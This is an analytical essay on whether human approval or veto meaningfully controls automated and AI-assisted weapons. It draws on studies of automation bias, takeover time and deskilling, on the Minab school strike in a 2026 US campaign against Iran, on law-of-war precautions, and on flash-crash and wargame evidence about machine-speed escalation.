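Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a person who formally has the final say over an AI system can still lose some control of it through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Doctors reviewing a chatbot's advice may miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for doctors with error-free advice. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may reflect help from the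 good advice rather than harm from the bad.

The military evidence is more mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy in 7 or 10 seconds. The cadets then saw a recommendation labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made them right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test three years earlier.

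Cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than civilians, and the AI label made little difference to the cadets. The researchers conclude that cadets trust such systems more appropriately, but the difference may reflect skill at recognizing aircraft more than resistance to automation. In untimed practice, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. Civilians identified 52 percent, which is about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

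Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true and relevant, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether a particular answer was right. Patriot crews in 2003 had also heard that their system was reliable, which was true against the ballistic missiles it had been firing at.

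*Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports the opposite tendency in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the machine, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. In a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), a researcher who ran an experiment of this kind with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reports that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information. The researcher also argues that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

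That is a fair warning against assuming that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests, but it is weaker evidence that a veto would work. These experiments compared trust in machines with trust in people, and soldiers could trust a machine less than they trust an analyst and still miss most of its errors. Also, withholding approval takes no effort, but a person with a veto has to act on a doubt within seconds. Some people do, such as the drivers who cancelled automatic lane changes.

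### Getting back into the picture

Researchers define "situation awareness" as knowing what is around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. A person who hands a task to a machine can lose this awareness and then needs time to rebuild it.

Some automated cars ask the driver to take over, so carmakers need to know how long that takes. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a review of 129 experiments in which the average takeover time was a little under 3 seconds, but an average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. The participants took between 2 and 26 seconds when they had been monitoring the car, with a median of about 4.6. The median was about 6.1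 seconds when they had been reading a newspaper.

Drivers react faster in an emergency, so these figures probably overstate how long an alarmed supervisor would need to respond. But the figures measure only how long drivers took to take back the controls, and a driver can do that before understanding the traffic. A missile supervisor who needed 4.6 seconds to take control would have about one second left to judge the target and abort a 6-second shot.

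If the computer waited for a veto, the supervisor would have more time. The ship's crew had 13 seconds to decide about the faster missile. Commander Robertson's crew in the Red Sea needed 9 to 20 seconds, and they were already concentrating on the fight. If regaining awareness added even 5 seconds, their fastest decision would take 14 seconds and come too late. The slower missile allowed 60 seconds, so the same delay would hardly matter.

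Onnasch and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment by how much of the task the machine did, then correlated that ranking with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation worked, people tended to perform better with more of it (0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to do the job themselves, they tended to perform worse the more automation they had been using (−0.34, from nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29, from 11 experiments).

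The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analyzing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure seems to be based on only two of them. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps a person mentally involved. If so, a computer that identifies a track and leaves the firing decision to the crew should reduce the crew's awareness less than one that also decides to fire.

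An experiment with a simulated weapon provides similar evidence. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled weapon release. Pilots who kept control responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This favors approval over a veto when there is time for either, because approving each shot keeps the person involved.

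Onnasch's correlations are a limited guide to missile crews. They use rankings, so they show how consistently performance fell but not by how much. Students took part in most of the experiments, and a complete breakdown is easier to notice than a confident misidentification. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict human performance in complex real systems. The loss also isn't inevitable. de Winter and colleagues cite driving studies in which automation improved awareness, because drivers with a reason to stay attentive had more attention for the road.

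### Losing the skill

Even an attentive supervisor may be out of practice at the judgment the veto requires. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to keep a model plane level and on target, then returned after one to two years. In their first 15 minutes back, they did worse than at the end of their practice. People generally forget step-by-step procedures faster than this kind of steering. Checking a track's speed or IFF is such a procedure, so crews may lose more of their skill, and they don't get 15 minutes to warm up.

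Such experiments show what happens when people stop practicing, but there is little proof that automation itself erodes skill. A fair test would have one group use the automation for a long time and another work without it. Most researchers have had to settle for comparisons over time or between people who chose how much to use it.

The best-known recent example comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers carried out without AI. In these examinations, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths, and in 22.4 percent afterward. The drop occurred within months among experienced doctors, though changes in the patients or the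 doctors' workload may explain part of it.

For Patriot crews, the larger problem may be that they never acquire the skill. Hawley says the Army moves soldiers out of hands-on air-battle jobs before they become truly proficient. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The 15 operators among them averaged 2.9 years of experience with the system, and the eight trainers averaged 13.

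### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley concluded from more than 35 years of work on Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. The crew may have a veto and a written duty to supervise, but it will not stop the computer's mistakes if it can't tell when the computer is wrong. In the decision model, a veto that never stops a wrongful shot gives the same results as no review.

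He describes current systems as stuck in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. A person must still step in at critical moments but is badly placed to do so. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call this a Catch-22. Designers automate a job because they think the computer does it better, then ask the operator to know when the computer has done it badly.

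A more accurate machine can make its mistakes harder for a supervisor to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a machine misidentifies 2 percent of harmless tracks and its supervisor catches half of those errors, so 1 percent get through. If an upgrade cuts the machine's errors to 0.5 percent but the supervisor now catches only a fifth of them, 0.4 percent get through, so the upgrade helps. If the upgrade cuts errors only to 1.5 percent and the supervisor catches a fifth of them, 1.2 percent get through, so the system is more dangerous even though the machine is more accurate.

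So giving a supervisor a veto is not always worse than manual control. It depends on how much the machine improves performance and how much the human's performance drops when supervising, and a military can't tell by testing only the machine. Hawley is more pessimistic than these numbers require. He says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for that job.

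### Remove the person, or repair the job?

People draw two opposite lessons from this evidence. One is that a supervisor who adds nothing should be removed. The post takes money and staff, and the supervisor may sometimes veto a correct shot. Having a supervisor can also give false comfort. Hawley complains that officials consider a weapon to be under human control even when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

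But a machine may make many errors even if its supervisor catches none. If it does, the supervisor's failure to catch them is at least as strong a reason to avoid the automatic mode as to remove the supervisor. Removing the supervisor makes sense when the machine is good enough alone, or when the alternative is worse. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, where a supervisor who trusted the system too little could interfere with it.

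The other lesson is to fix the conditions that make supervision fail. How far that can work depends on how much training, displays and forced checks have helped, and how many seconds each one takes.

The Navy spent more than ten years on research after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the Navy concluded good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, which crews can't build without deep technical and tactical knowledge. The Navy also concluded that Aegis operators should practice adapting to ambiguous situations and train as teams as well as individuals.

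The Army found this hard to put into practice. A Patriot unit that trained on new software in 2005 and 2006 completed the training events but did not meet the performance goals for individuals and crews. More than a decade later, Drzymala and colleagues interviewed soldiers, who ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most harmful of eight problems. The soldiers ranked automation bias near the bottom, although the technical specialists among them worried about it more. A crew that doesn't understand the system may also struggle to notice that it trusts the system too much.

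Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training but did not test them. The case that crews need more training is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many errors it would prevent. A short course also seems insufficient, judging by the doctors who followed ChatGPT's mistakes. Training has the clear advantage, for a weapon with a tight deadline, of adding nothing to the time a decision takes, though it takes up months or years of soldiers' careers.

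**Displays.** The Navy's program also produced new screens for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. They showed a track's recent history and the evidence for and against its being a threat. On the Vincennes, such a history would have shown the airliner climbing. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested the screens with experienced officers in simulated scenarios during the 1990s. Officers using them identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. They also needed fewer messages to clarify what was happening, so the screens probably saved time. But these officers were making the decisions themselves, and a supervisor who has been out of the task for hours might benefit less.

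Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the 2014 meta-analysis, argues in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013) that intuitive displays may partly protect people's performance when automation fails. He cites an experiment with a remotely operated rover in which sounds and visual cues reduced the loss of situation awareness.

Explanations from an AI are a less certain remedy. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made people less reluctant to follow the machine and, according to the researchers, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Less reluctance helps when the machine is right, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. A display of altitude readings gives the supervisor something to check, while a sentence explaining why the computer classified the track as a missile may only make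 a wrong classification more convincing.

A designer can also require the supervisor to do something before the machine acts, but this can easily become a formality. Designers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but Hawley and colleagues note that operators can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine and command climate determine whether an institution treats judgment as a duty or as friction. Crews whose commanders reward speed will learn to get through the check quickly.

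*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three checks meant to make people think for themselves when an AI advises them. In the online study, 199 people made a series of meal-planning choices with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to ask for the suggestion, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these checks reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing an explanation, but they did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective checks least.

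A 30-second wait would use half of the decision time against the slower missile and more than twice what the crew has against the faster one. Asking the supervisor to identify the track before seeing the computer's answer would take less time. The cadets had 7 to 10 seconds for a simple version of that task, with the identifying features in front of them. Under good conditions, such a check might fit within the faster missile's 13 seconds. But the check matters when the supervisor and the computer disagree, and the crew would have almost no time left to resolve the disagreement.

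## Does the argument extend from stopping missiles to choosing targets?

A 30-second check uses up half the time left to stop a missile that is 60 seconds away, but the same delay does almost no harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. Even so, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes autonomous targeting as spreading into ground operations and cities.

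Missile defenders have to act before the missile hits, but the attacker in a planned strike chooses when to strike and can usually wait. The target of a planned strike is also harder to identify. An object diving toward a warship at twice the speed of sound has few innocent explanations, but a warehouse may hold rockets or flour, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer protecting his sheep. Someone has to work out which, often from old records and aerial or satellite images.

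In the decision model's missile barrage, where 60 percent of approvals came in time, the break-even point was a wrongful engagement 252 times as bad as a miss. If the targets are buildings, so that 99 percent of approvals come in time, and nothing else changes, that ratio falls to about 6. A miss is also less serious, because it may only mean striking the building a day later.

### Targets that will not wait

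Some targets do have to be hit quickly. A mobile missile launcher may come out of hiding, fire and drive away. Suppose it stays in the open for 10 minutes, detecting it takes one minute, and the attacker's missile flies at 800 km per hour. With no human review, the attacker can hit it from up to 120 km away. With a three-minute review, the limit is 80 km. From 200 km the flight alone takes 15 minutes, so removing the reviewer would not help. Review therefore reduces the range from which an attacker can hit the launcher, but the attacker can make up for this by keeping more drones close to where launchers hide.

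A launcher that has just fired can also be identified by its behavior, much as an incoming missile can. Before firing, the launcher may look like any other truck.

Even when a military has only seconds to fire at a fleeting target, it may have had hours to check the target first. Lawfare describes a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The military feared an imminent attack on Kabul's airport and had followed a man's car for about eight hours without finding out that he worked for an aid group.

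Drones that lose their control link are harder to judge, and the judgment depends largely on when the link fails. If an operator picks out a tank and jamming cuts the link 600 meters short of it, a drone flying at 30 meters per second travels without an operator for 20 seconds, but a person has still chosen the target. If a drone instead searches an area for half an hour without a link, its software has to identify tanks without an operator. The international lawyer Heller describes Russia's Lancet drone in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* as circling a set area and then attacking a preselected target, though he notes that a person normally supervises it.

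Searching for targets is also technically difficult. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. That figure doesn't show how often such a drone would attack something else by mistake, such as a tractor.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026 is an example of AI-assisted targeting in which the attacker set the pace. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

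In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in weeks. He said the two systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronize targeting across the region from weeks to hours. He did not say which steps now take seconds, and he gave no figure for mistaken strikes.

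On the first day, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, which Just Security describes as ten times what they could process before Maven. That is one target every 86 seconds, though each could have received more attention than that because many people can work at once. But if a careful review takes two hours, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or 50 analysts working five eight-hour days.

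Analysts still maintained the intelligence records, staff built and vetted target lists with Maven's help, and commanders supplied the lists for the strikes. In these accounts, Maven proposes targets and people approve them, so the campaign kept humans in the loop, at least formally.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. As of November 26, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

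The school and a neighboring Revolutionary Guards base had once shared a compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show a single site in 2013 and, in 2016, a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. US databases still listed the compound as military after the change.

A Bloomberg investigation in September drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026) relays its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a newsletter hostile to the administration. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. By then the school had a soccer pitch and playground markings visible from space.

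In the first accounts of the Iran school strike, officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign.

Later reports complicated this account. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders ignored warnings about outdated intelligence. Common Dreams relays that two of those sources blamed "expediency", because the commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly. Bloomberg's sources blamed outdated intelligence, deep cuts in the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag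 old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If the anonymous sources are right, the evidence that haste contributed is fairly strong, because someone had raised the problem and commanders chose not to spend time on it. But the record had been wrong for about a decade, so haste did not create the error, and a slower campaign using the same record could have hit the school too.

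The case against AI is weaker, because none of these accounts shows Maven turning good data into a bad target. If Maven contributed, it was because it made the pace possible and because staff counted on it for a check it wasn't performing. Counting on it in this way resembles automation bias, except that staff relied on the absence of a warning rather than on a recommendation.

Better image recognition at the moment of attack might not have helped, because the missiles hit a building that was exactly where the database placed it, and the mistake was about who used the building. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, and at under 30 percent in bad conditions. The technology has improved a lot since those figures were produced.

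Automated checks can use a machine's speed to prevent mistaken attacks. A computer could have compared the record with a newer picture, for example. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts have suggested automated checks against public services such as Google Maps. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that the US command for the region has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

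### When approval is not control

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members of Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Feldstein later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence and make sure a target is legitimate.

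*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) cites a report of operators authorizing as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. A trained reviewer may well be able to confirm in that time that a vehicle is a tank, but can't discover that somebody fenced off a school in 2016 unless the file already contains a recent picture. The reviewer's control therefore depends on what other people put in the file days earlier.

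In July, three House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. It would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The second requirement is more useful than the first, but it could fail in a case like Minab, where the outdated database was itself a non-AI source. To catch that error, the second source would have had to be recent and independent of the database.

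Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. He cares more about whether anyone checks the results afterward than about whether a person or a machine decides.

### Can an attacker run out of time on purpose?

The law of war already requires attackers to check their targets. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians when choosing weapons and methods, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Article 52 adds that if it is doubtful whether a building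 such as a school is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

Several states have defined "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander with 1,000 targets to strike on the first day of a war could argue that a longer check was not practicable.

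This argument is much stronger for operators than for planners. An operator with 45 seconds and a file that looks complete may have done everything feasible. But Article 57 also covers the people who plan the attack, and they decided how many targets to strike on the first day and how many analysts would review them. Those decisions created the shortage of time, so the shortage can excuse the planners for a missing check only if there was a good military reason for the pace.

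There can be a reason to choose targets quickly. Surprise matters on the first day of a war, because leaders go into hiding and crews move their missiles. The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, and a week's delay might have let him escape. The need for surprise applies less to a walled compound than to a leader or a missile launcher, although the people and equipment inside can leave too. A planner could start with the targets that might move and hold off on those with old records until someone had looked at a new image.

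The rest of the campaign also suggests that there was time for a delay. By July, the US commander for the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to O'Connor, yet the war was still going on in late November. The planners did not know any of this in February.

The checks were ordinary. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a program, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the civilian-harm team at the regional command had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. If a government cuts the staff who do a check, its later claim that there was no time for the check is not very convincing.

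In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US planners placed a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address. A committee advising the war-crimes tribunal's prosecutor wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. It also thought the duty to do everything feasible was high but not absolute, and it did not recommend pursuing the aircrew or the senior leaders who had received wrong information. This suggests that the duty covers the design of the system, but that a failure there may not make any individual a criminal. Whether the Minab strike broke the law depends partly on who saw the warnings and what they expected to gain by going ahead, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

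### Comparing machines with actual soldiers

The best argument for autonomy in attack rests on the limits of human soldiers, not on speed. Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to many biases. In his reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he proposes a test under which a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would.

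He expects machines to pass the test in some settings long before others. They may outperform people in the air and at sea fairly soon, but he thinks doing so in close fighting in dense cities may take decades or never happen.

Heller also argues that much of the law depends on visible facts, such as a uniform, a tank or raised hands, which machines can learn to recognize. He accepts exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Machines can train on far more situations than soldiers can, and no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death. He asks what the moral argument is for using the soldier if the machine kills fewer civilians.

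Schwarz and Renic give a moral answer and a practical one. Their moral answer is that only someone who understands what a death is should decide to kill, and that programming a weapon in advance is not the same as deciding at the moment of the attack. Heller replies that this position would forbid a weapon even if it saved lives. Testing the weapon will not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

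Their practical answer is that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine, the reverse of the mistake he criticizes. They want people to judge these systems by how militaries actually use them, which they think is mainly for speed and volume, as in the example of 80 approvals an hour. That rate is good evidence that approval can become mechanical, but it also supports Heller's view that a human in the process is not much of a safeguard.

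The number of strikes is a bigger problem for Heller's argument than he acknowledges. His test compares how well a machine and a soldier comply in a given situation, but a faster system may also create more of those situations. Suppose people carry out 100 strikes and 2 percent are wrongful, while a machine carries out 1,000 and 0.5 percent are wrongful. The machine's error rate is a quarter of the human rate, but it carries out five wrongful strikes instead of two. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the extra 900 strikes achieve.

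Marta Bo, another critic, points out that comparing the two is difficult when nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors. Heller concedes that the concern is legitimate, but thinks psychological experiments and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy can fill part of the gap. That evidence would not have revealed much about Minab, where nobody had to aim under fire.

Heller's test also needs to compare the machine with a person who has as much time as the attacker could reasonably provide, plus whatever help the machine can give. A machine will look good next to an analyst who has 45 seconds, but in a planned strike the attacker could have given that analyst an hour. Even with this fairer comparison, the test could justify removing people from some attacks, but the reason would be the machine's better performance rather than the deadline.

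### A firefight in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision made under real time pressure. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

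Ramos concludes that a person should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. His own story gives mixed support for that. He weighed three kinds of report and knew the people who made them, and he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. No machine could have taken responsibility in that way. But his judgment did not prevent the mistake, and an exhausted officer under fire is the kind of decision-maker Heller has in mind.

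The three reports may also have been less independent than they seemed. Soldiers who have heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to think they see enemies through a scope, much as the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker. A machine that received the same reports might also have fired, and sooner.

Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, settings close to those Heller lists. They disagree about city streets, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos believes AI is structurally unable to make that judgment, while Heller would decide based on the evidence. Heller's position is safer on that point, because predictions that AI will never manage some task have often been wrong.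 But he puts a heavy burden of proof on the state, and the Pentagon's published figures for Iran, which count targets and hours saved, fall far short of meeting it.

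## If an opponent removes its humans, must others follow?

Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, asked how the United States should respond if a competitor builds weapons that choose their own targets and decide faster than American forces do, even if they decide badly. Comparing a machine with a soldier doesn't settle this question. Under Heller's test, a state would keep its people until its machines complied with the law at least as well. Work worries that a state that waits might lose a war to worse machines.

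People who share this worry often cite the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from his study of air combat. In Boyd's account, a pilot who completes the cycle sooner changes the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change, so even an opponent who reasons well is always responding to a situation that no longer exists.

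US policy has moved in this direction. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles to keep pace with China. Officials insisted humans would always be in control, but *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster machines to push people into supervisory roles. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth telling an audience in early 2026 to question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and "accelerate like hell".

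### When does the faster side win?

Boyd's idea fits a dogfight well, because a fraction of a second can decide who gets behind whom. In 2020, in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing, although the program received its opponent's exact position.

Planning a strike involves many slower steps. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, that compared planning software with officers. In the second, the software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds and officers produced three in about 16 minutes, so the software was roughly 400 times as fast per plan. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) cites Major General Robert Claude as saying that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting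 for which sensor was right in particular weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true if the officers' plans also had errors.

The software did better in the third experiment. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that it produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable. Officers took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable. The comparison is between the best tools and typical officers, and the simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble before. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment but gives no times or error rates.

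These results are good evidence for using planning software, but much weaker evidence for removing the person who approves the plan, because the Air Force left the final decision to people. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check a plan and the aircraft need an hour to reach the target.

| | Planning | Checking | Flight | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers plan | 16 min | none | 60 min | 76 min |
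| Software plans, officer checks | 8 s | 2 min | 60 min | about 62 min |
| Software plans, nobody checks | 8 s | none | 60 min | about 60 min |

The software saves 14 minutes, and removing the officer's check saves two more. An opponent that skipped the check would be about 3 percent faster, which would rarely change the outcome. If the weapons were missiles one minute from their targets, the same two minutes could decide the battle. So the argument for following an opponent depends on how long everything other than the decision takes.

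Whether others must follow also depends on how bad the fast decisions are. If a good decision gains one unit and a bad one loses three, a machine has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to benefit its owner on average. In the second DASH experiment, the Air Force said that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. If commanders carried out every recommendation, the 70 percent version would lose an average of 0.2 units per decision, and running it faster would make the losses accumulate faster. A 90 percent version would gain an average of 0.6 units per decision.

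This partly answers Work. An opponent whose machines decide quickly but badly may do itself more harm than good. But a commander can't count on that, since the machines may decide well. The officers' 48 percent in the third experiment also shows that slow decisions can be bad.

Even when an opponent's speed is a real threat, the defender doesn't have to copy it. If the enemy sends autonomous attack drones, the defender may need guns that fire at drones automatically, but that doesn't mean its own attack drones should choose targets without approval.

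### When both sides are fast

A second reply to Work is that two fast systems may do something neither side wants before anyone can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, makes this argument in *Army of None* (2018) by comparing war with the stock market.

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. According to the US market regulators' report on this "flash crash", a large investor had started an automated program to sell futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market, when investors were already nervous. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about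 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

Then the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual stocks and tightened the older rules for the whole market. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops US stock trading for 15 minutes, long enough for people to find out what is going on.

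Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other. One side's drone might fire at another that came too close, and the other side's systems might treat the shot as an attack and fire back. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the dangers that analysts expect from military AI. A flash war could start even if every weapon worked as designed, because the danger comes from how the two sides' rules interact. Neither side can test its rules against the other's secret software.

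Markets also have two protections that war lacks. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, while a military can pause only its own weapons and hope the enemy does the same. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the flash crash by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a military can't reverse the sinking of a ship.

The comparison with trading is limited because ships and drones have to move, find each other and reload, which leaves time for people to make decisions. Trading programs interact millions of times a day through a shared system that carries out their orders almost instantly. The analogy is closest for cyberattacks and for forces already within range of each other.

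### What wargames have found

Nobody has fought a war between two largely autonomous forces, so most of the evidence comes from games. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study of conventional crises. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate.

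The study, which RAND calls exploratory, draws on a single wargame. A game like this can show a plausible path to unwanted escalation but not how often real forces would follow it. Using autonomy settings as signals is still worrying, because a government that gives its machines more autonomy to look determined leaves itself less time to back down.

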